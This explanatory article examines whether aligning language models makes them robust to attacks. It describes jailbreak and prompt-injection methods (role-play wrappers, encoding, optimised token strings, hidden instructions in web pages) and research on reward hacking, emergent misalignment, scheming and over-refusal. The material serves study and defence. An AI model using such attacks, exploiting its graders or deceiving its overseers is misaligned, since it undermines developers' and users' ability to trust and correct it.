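# Alignment and adversarial robustness: whether one brings the other, and how tests against known attacks can mislead

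## What "aligned" and "robust" each claim about a model

Alignment and adversarial robustness are two properties that developers want in a language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, and testers usually measure it on ordinary inputs. Adversarial robustness is how well that behaviour holds on inputs chosen to break it. An assistant can answer millions of everyday questions as its developers intend and still give forbidden material to a user who finds the right phrasing.

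Researchers disagree about how far making a model aligned also makes it robust. Some of that disagreement is about how models work, but a good deal of it comes from researchers measuring different things when they use the words "aligned" and "robust."

### An average and a maximum

Suppose a tester can give every response a loss: 0 if the model behaved as intended, 1 if it did not. Testers usually score alignment as an average:

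E[loss(x)], for x drawn from a distribution D

In words: take prompts in the proportions in which people ordinarily send them (that mix is D), and work out the loss to expect on a prompt picked at random. Robustness is a different quantity:

max loss(x), for x in a set A

This is the model's highest loss over all the inputs the attacker can use (the set A). It doesn't depend on how often the worst input turns up in ordinary use.

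A model's average failure rate can be close to 0 while its maximum over the prompts an attacker can use is 1. If a model fails on one ordinary prompt in ten million, a tester who draws 10,000 prompts at random has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. The tester would need about 30 million random prompts for a 95% chance. An attacker needs only one prompt that makes the model fail, and if the attacker can use it, the maximum is 1.

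Even if some prompt defeats a model, it may be hard to find. The right password gets an attacker past a bank's login page, but the page is secure because guessing the password would take too long. Attackers on language models can often do better than guessing, because they can use each reply to judge whether the last phrasing came closer. But a failed search shows only that the tester found no such prompt with that method and that amount of effort. The US standards institute NIST (2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can find.

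The worst-case formula is simplest in research on image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, write the attack as a search for the change δ to a picture x, with correct label y, that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible while the size of δ stays within a limit ε. If ε is small enough, a person can't see the difference. The set A is clearly defined here as every picture within ε of the original. Text has no such natural limit, because an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, so researchers have to decide and state which rewritings count.

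### How developers train for alignment

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet. Two other methods then shape its behavior.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect a small set of prompts with ideal answers and continue training the model on them. This adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make answers like these more probable.

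In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each, often from a second model trained on people's comparisons between answers. Training then makes highly rewarded answers more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely.

In their basic form, both methods improve the model's average performance over the prompts developers supplied, without searching for the prompt on which it does worst. In adversarial training, developers do search for such failures, and they also train the model to behave correctly on the attack inputs they find or write.

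### The vocabulary of attacks

We can illustrate most of the terms with a harmless example in which developers have trained a bookshop's AI assistant never to give away the ending of a detective novel.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. For example, a customer who wants the assistant to reveal a novel's ending might ask it to play the novelist's editor, going over the last chapter. The request for the ending is called the payload, and the story about the editor is the wrapper, the surrounding text meant to get the model to comply.

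In a prompt injection the attacker is usually someone other than the user. The customer asks for a summary of a page of reviews, and whoever runs the page has hidden a line in it that instructs the assistant to recommend one particular shop. This is possible because, as NIST explains, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and also has a "direct" kind, in which the user is the attacker.)

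A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. For the bookshop, the attacker might be a customer who wants an ending, sees only the assistant's replies, can type anything and will give up after a hundred messages. The threat model describes the set A in words and adds a limit on the attacker's resources. A claim of robustness has no definite meaning without a threat model, because an attacker with enough access can break nearly anything. For instance, an attacker who controls the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

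Attacks that work in the same way form an attack family. The editor story is in the same family as all other requests to play a part. Putting the question into Morse code belongs to another family, encoding. A string of odd characters that a computer search has tuned to produce a spoiler belongs to a third.

A static attack set is a fixed list of prompts that a tester applies unchanged to every model, such as the same 200 requests for spoilers sent to every bookshop's AI assistant. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the prompts in response to the particular model or defence. For example, a customer who notices that the assistant tends to refuse questions containing the word "murderer" might ask instead which characters are missing from the sequel.

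The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of targets attacked, that produce the unwanted behaviour, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a tester picks 20 novels and makes ten attempts on each. Fourteen of the 200 attempts work, and they are spread over ten of the novels. The success rate is 7% per attempt but 50% per novel. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports a success rate of about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts, which a rate of about 7% per attempt would produce if attempts were independent and equally likely to work. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records prompt-injection success rates declining over time, but the decline is informative only if the tests being compared allowed the same number of attempts.

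A judge, either a person or another model, also has to decide which responses count as failures. If the bookshop's assistant makes up an ending, a judge that checks only whether the assistant refused will record a successful attack, but one that checks the answer against the book will not.

### Four things people mean by "alignment"

In much safety testing, alignment means refusing harmful requests. Refusals are easy to count, but a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. This is also a failure of alignment, because no user or developer intended it.

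In a more demanding sense, an aligned model has good values that would guide it even in situations its trainers never thought of. A refusal rate can't establish this. One model may refuse because the answer would help someone do harm, and another because the request contains phrases that training paired with refusals, but the two behave alike on ordinary prompts.

A third sense of "aligned" is that the model obeys the right party. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. In a jailbreak, the user's intentions conflict with the developer's. In a LessWrong discussion under *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"*, one commenter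 pointed out that a model which gives a user forbidden instructions does what the user wants, and is misaligned only relative to the company that trained it to refuse. Another answered that the word doesn't apply at all, because the model is not acting as an agent but is being used by someone against its maker's wishes. Prompt injection can make a model fail in this sense without failing in the other two. An assistant that recommends a particular bookshop because of an injected instruction has taken orders from a stranger, even though the recommendation harms nobody and breaks no moral rule.

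Vision researchers use "alignment" differently, to mean how closely a model's representations of images match those of people or animals. Hoak and colleagues' title can mislead because their study uses this sense and includes no chat assistants. They tested whether more human-like image classifiers are harder to fool. The published version, a workshop paper by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, covers 144 models and 105 benchmarks. The benchmarks measure similarity to recordings from the visual cortex, similarity to human behaviour, or performance on engineering tasks such as recognising distorted pictures. They attacked the models with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four methods, at three small limits on how much each pixel could change.

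The overall link was weak. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 9% of the variation in robustness between models, and average similarity to behaviour at most 6%. Average engineering performance explained the most, up to 19%, though it has the least to do with being human-like. (At 100%, a model's score on the benchmarks would determine its robustness exactly.) At the strongest of the three attack settings, none of the three averages had a statistically significant link to robustness. The earlier version, with 118 models and 106 benchmarks, gave somewhat higher figures of 13%, 7.1% and 27%, so the link weakened as the collection of models grew.

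Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did. Models that classify objects by shape over texture, and models whose response to textures resembles that of the visual cortex, tended to keep more of their accuracy under attack. This is suggestive, but with 105 benchmarks, a few strong correlations will appear by chance. Some of the models had also undergone adversarial training, which may produce both the robustness and the human-like traits. Hoak and colleagues had to drop seven brain-inspired models because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. They suspect that earlier reports overstated those models' robustness because the attacks had failed for technical reasons.

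Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust image classifiers categorize pictures as people do. They took four classifiers with strong adversarial training, generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of them confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because two of them disagreed on every picture and the person had to side with one. One of the four could still have stood out as closer to people, but none did. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, whereas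 participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust training therefore left a real gap between models and people in how they sort pictures, but this is little direct evidence about whether a chat assistant will keep to its developers' rules.

### Two readings of a successful jailbreak

For language models, the sharpest disagreement is about what a jailbreak reveals. One reading is that the model never firmly held the values it appeared to have. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay on LessWrong, argues this from the clearest cases, such as requests for the recipe of a nerve agent. No trainer rewarded a model for answering those. The model has read enough to identify the request as harmful, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to stop it from complying. Yet attackers have succeeded by translating the request,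 moving it into the past tense or placing it inside a data file. A person who understood the rule against helping others do serious harm would recognise the harmful request in all of these forms. The essay concludes that training taught the model a narrow stand-in for the rule, which gives the right answers on prompts like those in training and fails elsewhere. This is called goal misgeneralisation. "Inner misalignment" is the broader worry that a model which behaves well in training is pursuing some other objective.

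The opposing reading treats a jailbreak as a security failure in a model whose values are sound. Many jailbreaks tell a false story in which answering would be the right thing to do. A commenter on the essay says of the assistant, "It's still aligned, it's just been conned," and adds that the con could hardly work on a model with no moral sense to appeal to. He argues that role-play attacks are different because a language model can produce many characters, and the attack replaces the well-behaved assistant with another character, whose conduct is not evidence about the assistant's values. The essay's author replies that the safety of the whole model is what matters, and that an assistant a user can so easily replace was never securely in charge.

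Neither reading fits every attack family. Treating a jailbreak as a con works well for attacks that use false stories but poorly for translation, since translating a request changes no fact that bears on whether to answer it. Strings of apparent gibberish contain no story. They look more like the invisible changes that make an image classifier misread a photograph, and nobody concludes from such an error that the classifier has bad values. The essay answers the objection that a jailbreak is merely a robustness failure by saying that models seem to know the rule while they break it. Its answer depends on this claim, but the essay includes no measurement of it. Supporting the claim would require showing that the model still registers the request as harmful at the moment it complies.

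The answer affects what a developer should do next. If the model was tricked, a filter that catches the trick fixes most of the problem. If the model only learned a stand-in for the rule, the filter leaves that fault in place, and the model could fail even without an attacker, in an ordinary situation that training didn't cover.

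## How alignment and robustness can support each other

If a model's good behaviour comes from a stable character, an attacker has to overcome that character whatever wording the attack uses. This is the main reason to expect alignment training to make a model robust. Robustness may also help alignment, because developers train models with automated graders, and a grader with exploitable mistakes will reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

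### How training could shape a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest version of the character explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*, a work from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They argue that to predict text as varied as novels, news articles and forum arguments, a language model needs some idea of how a wide range of people talk and act. On their account, later training on dialogues between a user and an assistant picks out one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model can already produce, and refines it.

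They offer a rule for predicting what a training example will do. Take a prompt x and a response y, and ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character. We can write this as a change in odds:

new odds of "malicious" = old odds × P(y | x, malicious) / P(y | x, helpful)

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is a malicious programmer rather than a helpful one start at 1 to 99. In a training example, the prompt asks for ordinary code and the response contains a hidden security hole. If a malicious programmer would write such code half the time and a helpful one only once in a hundred, this example multiplies the odds by 50, to about 1 to 2. A second example raises them to about 25 to 1. The numbers are invented and real training doesn't carry out this calculation, but it shows how a narrow set of examples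 could change a model's behaviour everywhere.

Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple coding requests, and its outputs began to include stated desires to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a plain loss of refusals because the model misbehaves on topics unrelated to the training data.

The best evidence for the character explanation is that training on insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for such code. Both programmers in the formula would write the code when asked, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. An explanation based only on the model's outputs would not easily account for this, because the outputs are the same whether or not the user asks for insecure code.

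The hope is that good training can make a model robust in the same way. If the bookshop's assistant learned only separate responses, such as refusing questions that contain the word "murderer", a customer who asks in Morse code may get the ending. If training instead made it a bookseller who doesn't spoil novels, it should refuse that customer too, because its character doesn't depend on how the question is written.

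But a prompt is also evidence about which character is speaking. A customer who writes several pages of dialogue with an indiscreet editor raises the odds that the next line belongs to the editor. Whether this succeeds depends on the starting odds. A prompt that multiplies them by 1,000 turns 1 to 99 into about 10 to 1, but turns 1 to a million into only 1 to 1,000. So the character explanation supports robustness only if training makes the good character very probable. Even then, it explains little about strings of gibberish, which fit no character.

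Researchers also disagree about emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice give directly harmful recommendations. A single "evil" character would not produce that difference. Two different bad characters might, but if researchers can add a character to explain each new result, the explanation predicts very little. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training could be used to predict its score on that question afterwards. This fits the idea that training draws on something already in the model, though it need not be a character.

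Other results are less supportive. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, which was evidence that good behaviour spreads as easily as bad. When Rao and colleagues controlled for differences in response length, most of that rapid recovery disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations based on evidence from inside the models, such as "persona vectors", which researchers find by comparing a model's internal activity under evil and kind instructions. It argues that these explanations depend on subjective definitions and particular datasets, so they may not generalise.

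### OpenAI's test of beneficial traits

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a direct test of whether good behaviour spreads. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. They then had a language model write realistic conversations, each testing one trait in one of twelve fields, such as health, law or engineering. Each conversation had a marking scheme.

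In one of them, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a VIP visit in 50 minutes. The change would require a firmware update, and most of the robots are in the middle of a job. The marking scheme rewards an answer that finds a workaround or updates only a few robots on their chargers, with clear conditions for stopping.

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The baseline received only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other model, they replaced 5% of that data with the trait conversations.

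On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406. Some gain was to be expected, since these conversations came from the same process as the training data. Results on 53 independently built evaluations of deception, safety, health advice and similar matters are more informative. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did statistically significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3.

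In the first of two further runs, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model did on seven. The improvement therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from the conversations alone.

In the second run, they used only health conversations for the 5% and tested the model outside health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and declined significantly on one. The largest gain they describe was in coding, where the score for not cheating on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400. It is hard to see how rules about medical advice could produce this gain, so it is the study's best evidence of a general effect. However, on the test drawn from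 research on emergent misalignment, the model scored 0.877 against the baseline's 0.840, a difference well within chance. In a blog post about the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) say that the health finding surprised them at first and partly inspired the work, so they had not predicted it.

The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. To check whether these extra refusals explain the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on prompts that both had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

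That average overstates how broad the improvement was, because seven of the twenty evaluations test the traits that were trained. Those seven improved by about 0.20 on average, and the other thirteen by about 0.06. On the prompts that both models answered in a test of scheming (secretly working against instructions) and two tests of deception, their scores were within about 0.01 of each other. Those prompts may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that the gains on these tests came only from refusals. But the evidence for broadly better judgement is weaker on deception than it appears from the headline figures.

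A model could also score better on tests by learning to recognise them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used conversations from real ChatGPT traffic or similar sources, which are harder to recognise as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, though by an average of only 3.6 points.

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations and found only a very weak tendency for models that did well on one alignment test to do well on others. We might expect a stronger tendency if one underlying character produced good behaviour of every kind. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.107, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. This is more than shuffled scores would produce, but it fell to 0.063 after they removed the effect of general ability. Even two tests of the same fault, cheating to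 earn a reward, did not correlate strongly with each other.

The scores have some pattern in common, since a single factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation between models, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% when the scores were shuffled. But most of what these tests measure seems to be specific to each test. All 13 models also came from one company, and if their characters are similar, the differences between them would reveal little about how character works. The training experiment is better evidence for a shared cause than these correlations, because only the training changed.

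### Resistance to hostile prompts and harmful training

Better scores on 53 evaluations are mostly evidence of alignment. To test robustness, Jagadeesh and colleagues put one of three character descriptions at the start of each conversation. One describes a bad medical adviser who is overconfident and leaves out important considerations. Another is meant to draw out forbidden responses about mental health. The third describes a careful medical adviser, to check whether the model had stopped following such descriptions altogether.

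Across five health and mental health evaluations, the bad adviser prompt cut the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's score fell less than half as much, from 0.455 to 0.336. With the mental health prompt, the baseline's score fell to 0.184 and the trait-trained model's only to 0.423. The careful adviser prompt raised both models' scores by about 0.09. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that the trait-trained model became harder to steer towards harm but remained easy to steer towards good conduct.

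The differences are large, but the attack was weak. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same descriptions on both models and report no attempt to revise them in response to the trait-trained model's answers. In security testing terms, this is a static attack set with two harmful prompts, both role-play attacks. A real attacker would see that the mental health prompt had nearly stopped working and try another. The scores are also averages over many conversations, so we cannot tell from them how bad the worst case is.

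The test also resembled the training, since health was one of the twelve training fields and the instructions for writing the training conversations called for adversarial framing in some of them. The result is good evidence that trait training reduces the average damage from ordinary hostile role-play, but it doesn't show whether the training helps against encoded requests, optimised strings or a persistent attacker. Jagadeesh and colleagues call for tests with stronger prompt attacks.

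They also tried a different threat model, in which the attacker can retrain the model. They fine-tuned two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far their scores fell. (The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave.)

| Evaluation | Fall in model with no reinforcement learning | Fall in trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
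| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model Spec compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Fine-tuning taught both models to give bad medical advice, as intended, but the damage spread less in the trait-trained model. On the three evaluations outside health, it lost 0.26 less on average. We would expect this if the trait training had made a good character more probable, so that a limited number of bad examples no longer outweighed it.

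The comparison can't show that the traits were responsible, because the other model had received no reinforcement learning at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding might by itself make a model's behaviour harder to change. The missing test is to apply the same harmful fine-tuning to the baseline that had the same amount of standard reinforcement learning. If that baseline resisted just as well, this experiment would no longer be evidence that a model's character protects it.

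### A case where good examples did not spread

Three months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a less encouraging result. Midtraining is an extra stage of training on chosen documents, between the first stage, on general text, and the later stages that produce an assistant. The idea is that a model learns what to expect of AI systems partly from what it reads about them, so if it reads many stories about AIs that behave well, it may come to behave well itself.

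The experiment used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the aligned action, and another on 230,000 documents in which they choose the misaligned one. A third copy skipped this training. All three then went through the same training in reasoning and coding, with no safety training that might hide the effect.

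On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the training documents, the copy whose documents described good AIs did best and the copy whose documents described bad AIs did worst, as expected. Those two copies scored about the same on five of seven more realistic chat evaluations. On the other two, the good-AI copy did better on a test of blackmail, and the bad-AI copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The average scores of all three models did not differ significantly on tasks that required tools.

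The character explanation does not easily account for this result. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to training data. They cite an experiment in which a model was trained on repeated statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, and then answered in German when told to be Pangolin. If such training can change the language a model answers in, 230,000 stories about misbehaving AIs might be expected to make this model behave worse. Perhaps the stories gave the model little information about its own character because they described other, fictional AIs, or perhaps later training overrode their effect. OpenAI has no good explanation for why the misaligned documents sometimes helped, but suggests that they may have made failures easier for the model to detect, so that it learned good habits faster afterwards.

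The experiment tested one set of documents on one size of model at one point in training, and a larger dose might have worked. It also included no attack designed to break the model. Together with the trait study, it suggests that rewarding a model for its own good conduct does more than showing it accounts of good conduct. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody has yet run both methods on the same model. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* contrasts OpenAI's method with Anthropic's, which relies on a written statement of values, and notes that nobody has compared those two directly either.

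### Why alignment may need a robust overseer

The trait study, like most reinforcement learning of this kind, depended on a grader that could tell good answers from bad ones. The grader is usually a reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons between answers and whose scores guide the main model's training. Some safety researchers argue that this dependence makes robustness a condition for alignment.

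Their argument starts from the fact that a reward model makes mistakes. We can write its score for an answer y as

score(y) = quality(y) + error(y)

where quality is what people would say if they judged the answer carefully. Reinforcement learning can raise the score by finding better answers, or by finding answers that the reward model overrates. Searching for inputs that a model gets wrong is what an attacker does. The training process carries out this search automatically, even if the model being trained has no goals and no knowledge of the grader.

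A model trained this way may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, for example by writing long, confident answers because the reward model overrates them. Such a model is misaligned, even though no outsider has attacked it. The same reasoning applies to more ambitious proposals in which AI systems help people supervise models more capable than themselves, since the trained model will tend to exploit the supervisor if it can.

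In this argument, the overseer's robustness supports the alignment of the model it trains. Even a perfect reward model would not guarantee that the trained model resists jailbreaks, because that model could still fail on prompts unlike any in its training.

The danger also depends on how developers use the overseer. It is greatest when they train the model directly on the overseer's scores, and smaller when the model learns by imitating human examples, since there is then no score to exploit. A tool that only inspects the finished model puts no direct pressure on it to cheat, but some of that pressure returns if developers keep adjusting and retraining the model until it passes the inspection.

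### What over-optimisation looks like

The standard measurement of this problem is OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which tests how true quality changes as training pushes a reward model's score higher and higher. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with those of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgements of pairs of answers. They then optimised for the proxies' scores and recorded how the gold model's score changed.

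They used two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For both, they measured how far the resulting behaviour had moved from the original model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They called its square root d.

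The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For best-of-n, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation eats into the gains. The peak is at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole improvement has gone. For reinforcement learning, the formula was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

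which reaches its peak when log d = α/β − 1.

With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The improvement disappears at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers per prompt. Best-of-n therefore reaches harmful levels of optimization slowly. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each step starts from the model that the last step produced.

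Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt. It then predicted results well for up to 60,000 answers, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after all the results were in.

The fall after the peak is the important part. Suppose the proxy's errors were just random noise, in the simple case where both noise and quality follow a bell curve. Choosing answers with high proxy scores would then still choose better answers on average. The gain would be smaller than the proxy suggested, by the factor

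Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

but it would never turn into a loss. Since the gold score did fall, the errors cannot have been harmless noise of this kind. Either the noise had a less convenient shape, or optimisation was moving towards answers on which the proxy was systematically wrong.

Some other findings are reassuring. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than guessing. A larger main model did not exploit the proxy more. When Gao and colleagues compared main models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is evidence against the fear that more capable models will automatically exploit their graders more, but it is weak evidence because it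 comes from only two sizes, both small by today's standards.

The experiment is a limited guide to real training. The gold model is a reward model with its own faults, and the proxies stayed fixed throughout, whereas developers can update theirs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the effect changes with the amount of preference data. Developers therefore can't use the curves to work out how many human judgements would make a reward model safe to optimise against.

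### Can developers avoid the problem?

Defenders of standard training reply that the reward model only has to be accurate on the answers that the main model currently produces. If the main model starts to exploit a mistake, the bad answers will appear in the next batch that people judge, and the reward model will learn to mark them down. On this view, a fragile reward model forces developers to pay for more human judgements but does not make the final model misaligned. Defenders add that training has used human feedback more efficiently as models have grown.

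Whether this works depends on how well each correction generalises. A moderate number of rounds may be enough if each correction removes a whole class of mistakes. But if it removes only the mistake that people saw, the main model can find another, and the number of corrections needed could become impractical. The reply also assumes that people can recognise a bad answer, which is least likely to hold for the tasks where developers most want an overseer's help.

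People also disagree about how much harm a temporary mistake does. A model that exploits its reward model by writing nonsense is useless but not dangerous, and its developers have strong commercial reasons to fix it. It would be more worrying if training briefly rewarded a model for deceiving its grader. Later corrections might remove that habit, or they might teach the model to deceive more carefully. Gao and colleagues' experiment can't settle this because it measured the quality of answers, not what the models had learned about deception.

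Developers can limit how far training moves the model from its starting point, commonly by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two. In experiments, Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It kept the model from going too far past the peak but did not raise it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early is useful, but it gives up whatever improvement a better overseer would have allowed.

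Another approach is to do without a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization and related methods train the main model directly on people's comparisons between answers, so there is no separate grader to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, still rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. Correcting for length, to stop models from gaining by writing longer answers, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Even without a reward model, a limited set of comparisons doesn't fully capture what people want.

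Developers can also train the main model in ways that rely less on the overseer. Whenever they find that the main model has exploited the reward model, they could correct the reward model, return the main model to an earlier checkpoint, and train again from there. The main model would then keep nothing it had learned from the reward model's mistake, though developers would have to repeat part of the training. They could also keep some of their inspection tools out of training, so that training never rewards the main model for fooling them.

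## Why a model that behaves well on ordinary prompts can fail on chosen ones

Alignment training can protect a model against hostile prompts only if the good behaviour it teaches carries over to them. In 2023, the best automated text attacks mostly failed against an aligned chatbot, but this turned out to be weak evidence that the behaviour carried over.

### When a failed attack proves little

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues attacked three open models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). GPT-2 had no chat or alignment training. A version of LLaMA had learned to chat, but its developers had not explicitly tried to align it. Vicuna was a version of LLaMA with further training to avoid toxic replies.

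The attacks started from ordinary conversations and tried to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message but couldn't change the markers showing whose turn it was. Carlini and colleagues used two published methods, ARCA and GBDA, which automatically search for tokens that make the target phrase more likely.

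When the added tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. GBDA succeeded 16%, 10% and 1% of the time. When the tokens came before the question, ARCA succeeded 6% of the time on Vicuna and GBDA 0%. In that position, ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA, which had not been aligned, so the low rates on Vicuna are not evidence that alignment made it robust.

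So either Vicuna was robust, or the attacks were too weak to break it. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases in which a working attack was guaranteed to exist. They took fragments of text from Wikipedia, put many token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but if the text before the name contains an opening bracket, it may close the bracket instead. They chose outputs that occurred about once in a million tries, so they already knew at least one sequence that produced each output. The attack then had to find any sequence that did the same.

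ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Trying sequences one after another solved all of them, by construction.

These cases showed that a failed attack is weak evidence that no working attack exists. If a method finds an existing solution 11% of the time, a failed run should lower the odds that a solution exists by only 11%. The cases used GPT-2 and harmless words, so they didn't prove that a working attack on Vicuna existed. Testers can also use cases with a guaranteed solution to check any new attack before they treat its failures as evidence that a model is robust.

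Carlini and colleagues then attacked open models that accept pictures as well as text. Text is hard to optimise because an attacker has to swap whole tokens, but the colours in a picture can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can keep adjusting them in whatever direction makes a harmful reply more likely. The attack worked every time on every model they tried. One of these, Mini GPT-4, used Vicuna with its weights unchanged as its language model, so alignment that had mostly withstood the text attacks gave no protection against the picture attacks.

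A picture can put a language model into internal states that no text would produce, so this result left the question about text open. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed too, and they were soon proved right. The same year, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's internal calculations to choose which token to change next. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, ran GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model from Meta. It succeeded on 36.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark and 65.6% in another. These results show that optimised text can make an aligned text model comply with harmful requests, but they don't measure progress in attacks since the 2023 study, which used a different model and goal.

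### Two gaps in safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why a model that behaves well on ordinary prompts can fail on chosen ones, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. These objectives usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt on which they conflict. Suppose a customer gives the bookshop's assistant a half-written review that breaks off at "the murderer turned out to be", and asks it to finish the sentence. The habits of continuing text and following instructions both favour giving a name, and only the rule about spoilers favours refusing.

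Mismatched generalisation arises because a model's abilities come from far more varied text than its refusals do. That would explain why the bookshop's assistant might reveal an ending when asked in Morse code. It may have learned the code from internet text, while every example of refusing a spoiler was in ordinary English.

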